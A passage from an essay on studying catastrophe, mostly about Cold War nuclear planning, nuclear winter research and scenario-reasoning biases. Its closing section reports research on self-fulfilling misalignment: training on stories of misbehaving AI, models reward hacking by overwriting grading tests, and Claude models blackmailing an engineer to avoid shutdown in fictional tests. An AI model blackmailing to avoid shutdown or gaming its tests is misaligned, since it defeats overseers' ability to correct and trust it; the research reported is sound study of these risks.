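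People outside the government could not object to the plan because they did not know what it contained. While reviewers were attacking Kahn for discussing such casualties in public, the government kept its own estimates secret. As late as 2007 it had not declassified any version of the plan. Even inside the government, officials could suppress unwelcome studies. In 1957 John Morse, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the Pentagon had suppressed and destroyed every copy of a study which concluded that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all the effects of an explosion.

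SIOP-62 is therefore poor evidence against people who refuse to think about nuclear war, since the planners behind it thought about little else. The plan followed from a secret study that Eisenhower had requested, according to the archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*. SIOP-62 is better evidence against critics who would leave the thinking to the military in private, because three senior officials noticed a basic omission within months, but the staff they were criticizing could overrule them on the technical question.

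### Nuclear winter

Fires on that scale would also produce a huge amount of smoke. For decades, scientists who studied what nuclear war would do to the atmosphere looked at fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer instead. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) traces the first study of the smoke to Paul Crutzen and John Birks in 1982. They did not calculate its effect on temperature. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan did so in 1983, 38 years after Hiroshima.

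Turco and the others reasoned that soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but if the fires are intense enough to carry it into the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay there for years, spread around the globe and keep sunlight from the ground. They estimated that a war with 5,000 megatons of explosives would cause a "nuclear winter", bringing land temperatures to about minus 20 degrees Celsius within a month or so.

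People who knew nuclear weapons very well had missed the question. Edward Teller, the founder of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had never thought of it, according to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). Livermore scientists ran their own study in August 1983, after an early version of the paper had begun to circulate. They found that average land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere might fall by 5 to 10 degrees, and by up to 30 degrees in places. They had no way to calculate this without assuming that an atmosphere full of soot would clean itself as quickly as a normal one, an assumption they warned was clearly false.

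American attack planners were slower to take an interest. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, a 1985 report to the Pentagon found that the planners still did not consider how much smoke a target would create. They did not calculate fires, so they had no estimate of the smoke.

Critics of the 1983 paper objected that its model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and only crudely represented how rain removes soot. Many later studies in the 1980s found milder cooling, though most still found serious global effects. Research then nearly stopped until 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others used modern climate models. They found that smoke from a large war would cool the world by 7 to 8 degrees, and that a war between India and Pakistan would cool it by about 1.25 degrees and reduce rain and snow by a tenth.

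Michael Mills and colleagues found cooling of up to 1.6 degrees in a simulated India–Pakistan nuclear war. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory used the same scenario and climate model but found no nuclear winter, because much less soot reached the stratosphere in their simulation. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a burning Indian or Pakistani city. In 2020, a Livermore team led by Benjamin Wagman found an effect larger than Reisner's but shorter than Mills's.

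*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) argues that scientists tend to divide by employer. University researchers mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a large arsenal, doubt it. These interests are relevant, but they do not predict the results very well. An internal study at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, broadly agreed with Turco and his colleagues in 1983, and Livermore's 2020 study partly contradicted Los Alamos. Some scientists who predicted severe cooling also had political aims. Sagan, for example, wanted to cut the world's arsenals to between 500 and 2,000 warheads.

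Congress ordered a new assessment, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modeling. It found that many older studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of warheads, far more than countries could use today, and proposed scenarios with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how modern cities would burn or how people would respond. These uncertainties compound at each step, so the committee did not estimate how cold it would get. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same inputs to find out why their results differ.

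Newer work has not settled the dispute. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, reports on a University of Exeter simulation of a limited nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1 degree in the first year, and the disruption lasts about six years. But the researchers assumed that five million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, which is the point in question. An independent United Nations panel will report in 2027 (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*).

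Forty years of research have established that the world will cool substantially if a great deal of soot reaches the stratosphere, which nobody could have said in 1980. The research's effect on policy is harder to find. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the possibility of climatic effects only strengthened the existing policy of preventing war through deterrence. President Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of missile defense. Mikhail Gorbachev may have been more impressed. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said nuclear winter made him more worried about the arms race. But Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter significantly influenced the arms reductions of the late 1980s.

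### Hindsight and wasted speculation

A skeptic can object that these cases prove little because they were chosen with hindsight. Historians write more often about the questions planners should have asked than about the many that planners were right to ignore. Also, no war has shown that the omissions mattered as much as Eden or Sagan believed.

There is a good answer to the charge of hindsight about fire, because people raised the question at the time. In 1952 Bernard Brodie and two colleagues at RAND studied a five-megaton bomb dropped on a city and concluded that "a firestorm must be expected" as far as four miles from the explosion. They briefed officials, including President Truman. Burke and Kistiakowsky made the same point eight years later.

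The case for early study is weaker for nuclear winter. Experts in the 1950s knew that bombs start fires, and past volcanic eruptions offered evidence that particles high in the air can cool the ground. But nobody seems to have connected the two, and experts lacked the computers to explore the idea in much depth. A study in 1955 might have produced a guess that no one could check.

Some present-day cases avoid the problem of hindsight because the answer is still unknown. When the UN General Assembly voted in 2024 to create the panel on nuclear war, 144 countries supported it and Britain, France and Russia voted against, according to UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations. These three governments may have had reasons to oppose this panel and may still have studied the subject at home. If they have not, they are relying on assumptions about smoke that nobody has examined for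 them.

The complaint about waste is partly correct. During the Manhattan Project, Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, but hundreds of later tests did not ignite it. False alarms can also do harm. Scientific American's *Are We Too Afraid of Nuclear Weapons?* endorses the political scientist John Mueller's view that "nuclear alarmism" has had disastrous consequences, and argues that American fear of nuclear war helped drive the arms race.

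Still, a method of inquiry can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the example of the precaution, there are 22 false alarms for every correct one. The study remains worthwhile because the loss from a needless precaution is only 10, while the loss from a missed catastrophe is 1,000. But a much higher rate of false alarms would make the study worthless, even if it still caught 90 percent of the real dangers. If it raised an alarm in half of the cases where there was no danger, an alarm would lift the probability only to about 0.9 percent, which is too low to justify the precaution.

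## The objection that anything can be imagined

Some critics thought nuclear strategists would raise the alarm whether or not the danger was real. An imaginative analyst can describe how almost any catastrophe could happen, however unlikely, so a frightening scenario may be no evidence of danger.

### Green's case against Kahn

Kahn had found no serious attack on his method among his critics, but the political scientist Philip Green supplied one in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (1964), an essay for the magazine Dissent. Green accused Kahn of reasoning that the country must prepare for everything because anything can apparently happen in war, without giving any reason to think that any of his scenarios was likely. Green followed the essay with a book on deterrence theory, *Deadly Logic* (1966).

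Much of the essay's discussion of Kahn concerns a 1958 RAND study of civil defense that his first book drew on. Green found that Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million, and that he rarely repeated a figure. Kahn did not explain why he chose one number over another, so other analysts could not have reproduced the results.

An analyst can reasonably give a wide range of death tolls, since an attack on missile bases would kill far fewer people than an attack on cities. But the analyst has to say which attack goes with which figure, and why anyone should expect that attack. Otherwise a reader can pick 2 million to argue that a war is survivable, or 90 million to argue that the country urgently needs shelters.

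Kahn himself supplied the most damaging evidence. The study had concluded with some confidence that a country like the United States could cope with radioactivity, physical destruction or heavy casualties, if each occurred alone. But "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study," Kahn wrote, and he admitted to "some doubts" about what would happen if they all occurred together. In a real war they would, and people with radiation sickness would need hospitals that the blast had destroyed. Green added that Kahn treated an industrial economy as a collection of separate parts, as though losing some would have little effect on the rest.

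Green called Kahn's science "spurious", and he was almost as critical of strategists who relied on game theory. To calculate which strategy is rational, a theorist must first assign numbers to a country's goals. Green argued that if the theorist counts only the goals that deterrence serves, deterrence will come out as the rational choice. The result then describes a policy the theorist already favored and gives no one else a reason to adopt it. Kahn had not studied disarmament in comparable detail, although Green thought the dangers Kahn described were an obvious argument for it.

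A sound study will sometimes confirm what its author already believed, so the match between Kahn's results and his politics does not prove the results wrong. The match is more worrying when the author can choose the inputs freely, because someone who may use any casualty figure between 2 and 90 million can arrive at a favorite policy without noticing a bias.

Green objected to analysts who claimed scientific authority for their opinions about nuclear war, not to thinking about the subject. Albert Wohlstetter had chided the scientists at the Pugwash conferences, international meetings on arms control, because none of them had made an empirical study of the military operations likely in a nuclear war. Green replied that computers did not make studies like Kahn's any more empirical than the views of the philosopher Bertrand Russell. He would have left scholars of world politics and the "inspired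 guesswork of statesmen" to judge how much a nuclear power will tolerate in a crisis. Those judgments have no track record either, so Green's critique weakens the strategists' claim to special expertise more than it weakens Kahn's claim that somebody has to think about nuclear war.

Shuttleworth, reviewing Kahn's second book in New Left Review, also thought Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions. Kahn had compared his models to those of physicists, who pick out a few interesting features of the real world and calculate with them. But physicists can compare the calculation with a measurement to find out whether they have left out something important.

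### Schelling against Deutsch

Thomas Schelling tried to provide something like a measurement. In one of the experiments Green describes, two people who could not communicate each divided $100 into two piles, one for themselves and one for the other person. If their divisions matched, they kept the money; otherwise they got nothing. Most chose an even split. Schelling reasoned that some solutions are so obvious that people can settle on them without communicating. He thought the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them was just as obvious, so the United States and the Soviet Union might observe it even during a war.

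Green saw little resemblance between the volunteers and the superpowers. The volunteers shared a culture, played for small or imaginary stakes and had no reason to hate each other. The psychologist Morton Deutsch ran similar experiments that induced something closer to real hostility. He tentatively reached the opposite conclusion, that lasting understandings in the Cold War might be unlikely. Green asked why anyone should believe Schelling's experiments and not Deutsch's.

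The two sets of results are compatible, since people may find it easy to agree when they are friendly and hard when they are not. But neither experiment can show which group of volunteers is more like two governments in a nuclear crisis. A president who trusted Schelling's results might fight a limited war, expecting the other side to respect the limits, while one who trusted Deutsch's would try much harder to stay out of any war.

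There is now a little evidence for Schelling's view. Nuclear states have been through dozens of wars and crises without crossing the line he thought so obvious. That is some reason to think they can keep to it, but no reason to think they would stop at another line after crossing this one.

### When possibility is enough

Green's complaint applies to far more than Kahn's work. If a catastrophe deserves attention merely because it is possible, so does every other possible catastrophe, and there is no end to them. The indispensability defense would justify unlimited research and spending.

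Preparing for some of the scenarios would also require opposite actions. During the Cold War, American strategists worried that a Soviet first strike would destroy the country's land-based missiles in their silos. As *Politically Unthinkable* recounts, some of them proposed launching the missiles as soon as there was warning of an attack. This policy would keep the missiles from being destroyed in a real first strike, but it would start a nuclear war by mistake if a faulty computer reported an attack that wasn't happening. Both scenarios are possible, so a government that prepared for everything possible would have to both adopt and reject the policy. To choose, it needs some idea of whether the policy would prevent more wars than it caused.

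Each alliance also planned for a war that the other would start. NATO's planners expected to defend Western Europe against a Soviet invasion, while the Soviet Union's main scenario had NATO as the aggressor, perhaps exploiting an uprising in Eastern Europe. Western officials thought this absurd, but Soviet officials took it seriously, and each side regarded its own forces as defensive.

When the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability can seem to settle every decision. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for $10 and threatens to kill a billion people by magic if the passer-by refuses. The passer-by thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the threat is real. The expected loss from refusing is then a thousandth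 of a life. If a life is worth $10 million, that loss comes to $10,000, so handing over $10 seems worthwhile. A more skeptical passer-by might put the chance at one in a quadrillion, but the stranger can then threaten a trillion people on distant planets, which brings the expected loss back to $10,000.

Hardly anyone thinks the passer-by should pay. One reason is that lying about a trillion victims is as easy as lying about ten, so a bigger threat should be harder to believe. Another is that the stranger might be testing people for gullibility and carry out the threat only against those who pay. Nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities well enough to say which story is more likely, so the calculation gives no useful guidance.

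Nuclear war as a whole is different because the weapons and plans for using them exist, and the probability may not be tiny. Laplace's rule gave about 1.3 percent a year, and President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even". Neither figure is reliable, but if the odds are anything like these, many precautions are worth taking even without appealing to astronomical losses.

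A scenario can still turn into a kind of mugging if its defenders stop asking how likely it is. William Van Cleave called a Soviet first strike "the only prudent scenario" on which to base American strategic forces. Prudence is a good reason to insure against an unlikely event, but it does not show which of many unlikely events to choose.

### Why detail misleads

Scenario writers usually add detail to make a story believable, but each additional event the story requires makes the whole story less likely. If a path to war has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all six is about 1.6 percent.

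People often judge a scenario to be more likely when it includes more detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, whose personality fitted a feminist much better than a bank teller. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more likely. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report that 85 percent of respondents in one version of the experiment chose it anyway, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

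Professional forecasters did no better with a question about international politics. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for both events. The forecasters rated the more detailed scenario over three times as likely, although it could not happen without the simpler one. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that each group saw only one of the statements, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

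Tversky and Kahneman thought that people can judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone when the first is a plausible cause of the second. It is easy to picture a diplomatic break after an invasion of Poland, and forecasters may mistake the strength of that link for the chance that both events will happen. A war scenario with a convincing motive for every step can lead readers to make the same mistake.

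Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed story. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the effect did not appear in predictions of the team's record. Asking students to explain the imagined event made no difference in either experiment, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

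Imagining an event repeatedly may make it seem even more plausible. In the brain-imaging study *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, participants rated future events they had imagined often as more plausible than those they had imagined less often (an average of 2.93 versus 2.60), and also as more detailed.

These effects are small and mostly involve judgments about everyday matters, but strategists may spend years rehearsing the same war. An analyst can imagine a Soviet surprise attack equally well whether or not the Soviets are planning one, so imagining it has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change the analyst's estimate. If the attack seems more likely after a year of war games, without new evidence about Soviet intentions, the analyst should suspect that the games caused the change.

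Detail does not always mislead. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) notes that Tversky and Kahneman designed the Linda problem to produce the conjunction fallacy, which does not occur for most combinations of events. The paper attributes the fallacy to random noise in people's judgments. If two events are nearly equally likely, noise will sometimes push the estimate for the less likely one above the estimate for the other. But random noise should not make the average estimate for a combination higher than the average for one of its parts, so it does not easily explain the Istanbul result.

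A catastrophe unlike anything in the past may be hard to imagine. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* argues that people find it easier to construct futures that follow a familiar sequence than unprecedented ones. If people judge likelihood by how easily they can picture something, they may overrate a surprise attack that resembles Pearl Harbor and underrate a danger that resembles nothing they know. This may be why scientists studied nuclear war for decades without thinking much about smoke.

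### The opposite mistake

Breaking a question into parts can help correct for vivid stories, though breaking every scenario into steps and multiplying their probabilities may be a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65 percent of the students made it higher. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 percent made the mistake.

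But multiplying gives the right answer only if each probability takes account of the steps before it. Suppose again that there are six steps, each with a 50 percent chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance of all six is 1.6 percent. But a crisis that causes one step may make the others more likely too. If the first step has a 50 percent chance and each later step has a 90 percent chance once the previous ones have occurred, the chance of all six is about 30 percent. Treating the steps as independent would then underestimate the danger by a factor of nearly twenty.

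The person doing the calculation also chooses the number of steps. An event with a 50 percent chance can be split into ten steps, each with a chance of about 93 percent. A cautious analyst who is not that sure of anything might give each step 80 percent and get 11 percent for the event instead of 50. A skeptic who keeps adding steps can make almost any danger look negligible, much as an alarmist can make it look imminent by adding detail.

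Even a correct probability for one scenario may be a poor guide to how likely the catastrophe is, because there can be other ways for it to happen. If ten independent routes to war each have a 1.6 percent chance, the chance that at least one leads to war is about 15 percent. Showing that one route is improbable therefore does not show that war is. Yet in thirteen experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people thought an outcome less likely after learning the probabilities of the separate pathways to it, each of which is lower than the probability of the outcome itself. A careful report that lists ten routes to nuclear war, with a small probability for each, could thus leave readers less worried than they should be.

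### Whether scenarios can be ranked

Kahn's defenders can answer that analysts don't have to treat all scenarios alike. They can ask what would cause each step, whether any evidence bears on it, and whether the answer would change a decision. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* similarly argues that if a scenario is out of touch with reality, critics should attack that scenario and not the method.

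The debate over the Soviet first strike shows that such criticism is possible. According to *Politically Unthinkable*, land-based missiles carried less than a fifth of the American nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union. Even a perfect attack on them would have left submarines at sea and bombers on alert, with thousands of weapons for retaliation. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Senate in 1974 that neither side could be confident of disarming the other. The scenario's proponents also said little about why Soviet leaders would take such a risk. Edward Teller suggested in 1975 that the motive would be to drive American influence out of most of the world, and he thought the Soviets would not attempt nuclear blackmail for anything less.

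*Politically Unthinkable* argues that a credible scenario must explain why a leader would choose nuclear weapons when leaders in every crisis since 1945 have not. This demand is reasonable, and it makes any scenario in which a minor dispute suddenly becomes a nuclear war less credible. It is less useful for estimating the total danger, because a long period without nuclear war would be fairly likely even if the yearly chance of one were one percent.

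Analysts who tried to write realistic scenarios found that they could not imagine just anything. Schelling helped run war games during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and recalled that it was "extremely difficult" to write a believable story in which the two sides reached nuclear war step by step without doing foolish things. The players kept calming the crisis down, and Carl Kaysen, who took part, remembered that they did so whatever events Schelling introduced. This is evidence that scenario writing has some discipline. But the players knew that no one would die, so Green's doubts about the bargaining experiments apply here too. Designers of some other games also stretched realism to include the nuclear war their clients wanted in the game.

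Kahn only partly met the demand for ranking. According to The New York Review of Books, he had dismissed the "doomsday machine", a device that would destroy the world in retaliation, as impractical by the time he wrote *On Escalation* (1965). The book arranges conflict on a ladder of 44 rungs, from ordinary Cold War maneuvers to all-out "spasm" war. The ladder ranks the stages by severity but not by likelihood, which a planner with a limited budget also needs to know.

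When critics called his scenarios implausible, Kahn cited the First World War. He had asked colleagues to write a scenario for its outbreak, and the result seemed too implausible to accept. He concluded that analysts should treat even "remote" scenarios as "not implausible". The example shows that an implausible story can come true. But if analysts in 1913 had written a thousand implausible stories about the next few years, nearly all of them would not have come true, and Kahn's argument doesn't help identify the exceptions.

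The Hudson essay also recommends scenarios as "artificial 'case histories'" that can partly make up for the lack of real ones. Like a flight simulator, they can give officials practice with decisions they have never faced, but they are not evidence of what would happen, because whoever writes a scenario decides how it ends.

How much support a scenario needs depends on what its defenders use it to justify. McNamara's spare missile factory was cheap enough to justify without a likely scenario, and a few months of an analyst's time can be justified with even less. The first-strike scenario needed much stronger support because its proponents used it to argue for the MX, a new long-range missile, and against arms control agreements. More people came to accept it through the 1970s despite the technical objections.

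## The objection that thinking about catastrophe does harm

Speculation can do harm, as when supporters of the MX used a doubtful scenario to argue for the weapon. Some critics think that even careful study of a catastrophe is harmful. They fear that analysts will stop thinking about the people who would die, that an adversary will mistake preparation for a plan to attack, or that predicting a disaster will help to cause it. Kahn's argument fails if these harms outweigh the benefits of the study.

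### Moral numbing

James Newman, the mathematician and Scientific American editor who called *On Thermonuclear War* a tract on mass murder, reviewed the book for the magazine in 1961. He also accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*. These charges mostly concern Kahn's character and tone. The physicist Rudolf Peierls instead began his review of the book, *Agonising Misappraisal* (1961), by calling the refusal to think about unpleasant facts a common human weakness and warning that horror tempts people into fearful thinking as well as wishful thinking.

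Anatol Rapoport was a game theorist himself, so his criticism did not come from a dislike of mathematics. His *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) answered the strategists at RAND and elsewhere, and The New York Review of Books found it more strongly felt than his technical work. Rapoport proposed a different way of thinking, centered on conscience, and pleaded for "ideological disarmament" between the United States and the Soviet Union. Green had accused the strategists of false science, but a moral objection like Rapoport's would stand even if their science were sound, because game theory can help a government pursue a goal without establishing that the goal is worth killing for.

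One *Book Review* opened by asking whether people who see nuclear war as the greatest of human tragedies could begin a dialogue with the strategists. Carol Cohn tried it twenty years later. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), she describes attending a summer workshop on nuclear weapons in 1984 with 47 other college teachers. Civilian strategists taught it, and their calm disturbed her so much that she stayed for a year at the university's center on defense technology. She went to lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at different points in their training. She liked many of the men she met and found them unusually decent, so she looked to their language rather than their characters to explain their calm.

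Cohn called this language "technostrategic". In it, a "countervalue attack" meant destroying cities and "collateral damage" meant dead people. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Analysts also spoke of "surgically clean" strikes on weapons and command centers, although official estimates of the deaths ranged from 2 million to 50 million. According to a summary of the argument by IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, this vocabulary let strategists put off facing the consequences of nuclear weapons.

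Learning the language also made Cohn feel more in control and less afraid of nuclear war, and she enjoyed using it. She could talk about the weapons for days without once thinking of the people they would burn. When she asked informed questions in plain English, the analysts treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she used jargon, they gave her long and interesting answers, but she could no longer express her own concerns. The closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist instead of an expert.

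Cohn came to think the words were only part of the problem. Theories of "limited nuclear war", for example, assumed calm leaders who knew exactly which weapons had hit which targets and could still communicate with their forces. Saying "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" would not correct those assumptions.

Her most telling example comes from the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who argued that neither superpower would have a reason to strike first if both had only single-warhead missiles. Suppose each has 1,000 of them and needs two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. An attacker that fires all 1,000 will destroy 500 and have none left, while the victim still has 500. Krauthammer concluded that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed." This makes sense only if one counts weapons and ignores the thousand nuclear explosions that have just hit the victim's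 country, when none has hit the aggressor's.

Strategists can fairly reply that they count missiles in order to protect people. If a first strike would disarm the attacker, leaders have less reason to order one, and both populations are safer. Cohn answered that governments start wars for political or military ends, which a count of surviving missiles leaves out. She also found that analysts rarely asked whether the weapons could protect their society or might damage it. They would have called these questions separate from their work and outside their expertise, though not invalid.

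Kahn's reply that people want a surgeon to be detached therefore answers Newman's complaint much better than it answers Cohn's. Surgeons can safely be detached because they still judge an operation by what happens to the patient. Cohn's strategists were more like surgeons who judge it by the condition of the instruments, and feeling more strongly would not have helped them see what they had failed to measure. The war planners who left fire out of their calculations are a better example of this fault than Kahn, who wrote at length about death tolls.

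Cohn's evidence is limited to one observer's account of a single center, with no comparison group such as surgeons or peace campaigners. It is good evidence that the jargon dulled her own fear, but much weaker evidence about whether it made policy worse. Cohn recognized this and ended with a list of questions she still wanted to answer, including what role such reasoning actually plays in decisions about weapons.

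### Preparation that looks like a plan to attack

Building fallout shelters could make war more likely by weakening deterrence, which depends on each side believing that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation.

Suppose the whole Soviet missile force could kill 100 million Americans, and shelters would halve the deaths. Suppose also that accurate American missiles could destroy 90 percent of that force in a surprise attack, and that deaths are proportional to the number of Soviet missiles that survive. If the United States attacked with shelters alone, Soviet retaliation would still kill 50 million Americans, which should deter any president. With accurate missiles alone it would kill 10 million, and with both it would kill 5 million. A Soviet planner might then wonder whether an American president would accept 5 million deaths in a desperate crisis.

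American officials could insist that the shelters were only for defense, but Soviet officials could not check their intentions. Cohn found that American analysts reasoned the same way about the Soviet Union. Unsure what Soviet leaders intended, they planned as if those leaders meant to use every weapon they had, and then came to believe it. The same analysts called the MX missile a "damage limitation weapon". In theory it would limit damage to the United States by destroying Soviet missiles in their silos, but only if the United States fired first.

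A government can also decide to use its missiles because it fears losing them. Suppose Soviet leaders expect 60 million deaths if the United States attacks first and 40 million if they attack first, since the Americans could still retaliate. If they care only about minimizing deaths, they should attack once they think the chance of an American attack is above two-thirds (40 divided by 60).

Missiles with several warheads lower that threshold. If it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five enemy missiles, so whoever fires first gains a great deal. If striking first would reduce Soviet deaths from 60 million to 15 million, Soviet leaders should attack once they think the chance of an American attack is above 25 percent. American leaders can make the same calculation, so each side's fear increases the other's. Submarines have the opposite effect because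 an attacker cannot find them. If striking first would reduce deaths only to 55 million, the threshold rises to about 92 percent.

No nuclear war has begun this way, and real leaders have many reasons not to attack that these calculations leave out. But the misunderstanding behind the mechanism was real, since each alliance in the Cold War expected the other to start the war. It is harder to know how much shelters would have added to the fear. There was little evidence for Kahn's assurance that damage limitation would not materially raise the risk of war, or for confident claims that it would.

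Most of this danger comes from building and deploying weapons and defenses. A study of shelters protects nobody, so it would worry an adversary much less than the shelters themselves, although a Soviet reader might have taken a popular American book on surviving nuclear war as a hint about American intentions. Strategists also had to think about nuclear war to discover the danger, as RAND's analysts did when they studied the B-70 bomber. A government that refused to think about the subject could still buy shelters and accurate missiles, and would be less likely to notice how Moscow might interpret the combination.

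### Whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous

Speculation about AI carries an unusual risk because AI systems learn from what people write. Companies first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, much of it from the internet (pretraining), then train it further to be a helpful assistant (post-training). If the pretraining text is full of AI systems that lie and seize power, the model may learn that this is how AI behaves, a possibility researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* warns that publishing descriptions of AI dangers may make those dangers more likely.

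Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on web text without most of the material about AI, which was about 9 percent of the pretraining data. For other models, about 1 percent of the training text was invented articles, stories and papers in which AI systems either misbehaved or behaved well, and the rest was ordinary text.

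The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to find out whether any effect would carry over to new situations. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned answer at these rates:

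| Text about AI in the training data | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI near the end only | 67–74% | 60–68% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI throughout | 9% | 6% |

Text about misbehaving AI can evidently make a model choose worse answers, but the effect depends heavily on when the text appears in training. When researchers spread it throughout training, the rate of worse answers rose by only six percentage points on the questions the text covered and not at all on others. The effect was much larger, and extended to those other questions, when they added the text near the end. The benefit of removing text about AI is harder to interpret, because the filter removed neutral discussion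 along with stories about fictional villains.

The results are also a poor argument for avoiding the subject. Adding stories of good behavior worked far better than removing the subject, and many of those stories describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A model can apparently learn to behave better from text about the dangers that worry people.

Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned answer 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one that learned from stories of good behavior. Oddly, the model with misbehaving AI throughout its training data ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. A forum post by the same team, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, adds that harmless further training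 can move models back toward their rates before post-training.

Tice and colleagues trained each kind of model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Their models were also far less capable than the leading ones, and were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting over days with real tools.

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had found a similar effect in January 2025. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports an experiment on models that cheat by earning a high score while violating the intent of their task. The researchers trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude, Anthropic's model, often cheats this way, but gave no examples of the cheating. In the largest model, the cheating rate rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent. Documents claiming that Claude never cheats reduced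 it to 3.5 percent.

However, one of the smaller models did not cheat more, and realistic post-training eliminated the increase in the worst behavior, such as overwriting the tests that graded the model's code, though some milder effects remained. The researchers also used a very large number of documents encouraging the cheating, about 150 million tokens, to make any effect easier to detect.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a larger and more realistic system. Researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training. The versions differed in the expected direction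 on questions like those in the documents, but the harm from the misbehaving-AI documents tended to fade as reasoning training continued.

Tests of conversation and of independent work on tasks showed no consistent difference between the version of the model trained on documents about good behavior and the version trained on documents about misbehavior. On one test, the version trained on misbehavior did better. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document might make the issue more salient to a model, so that it later learns good behavior more easily, but has not tested this explanation.

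In tests with fictional scenarios, some of Anthropic's models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying it believed the original source of this behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful technical account, attributing the blackmail largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. The researchers think that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on expectations about AI that it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, along with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This shows that good stories can help, but not that evil-AI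 stories caused the problem, because the researchers did not test the effect of removing them.

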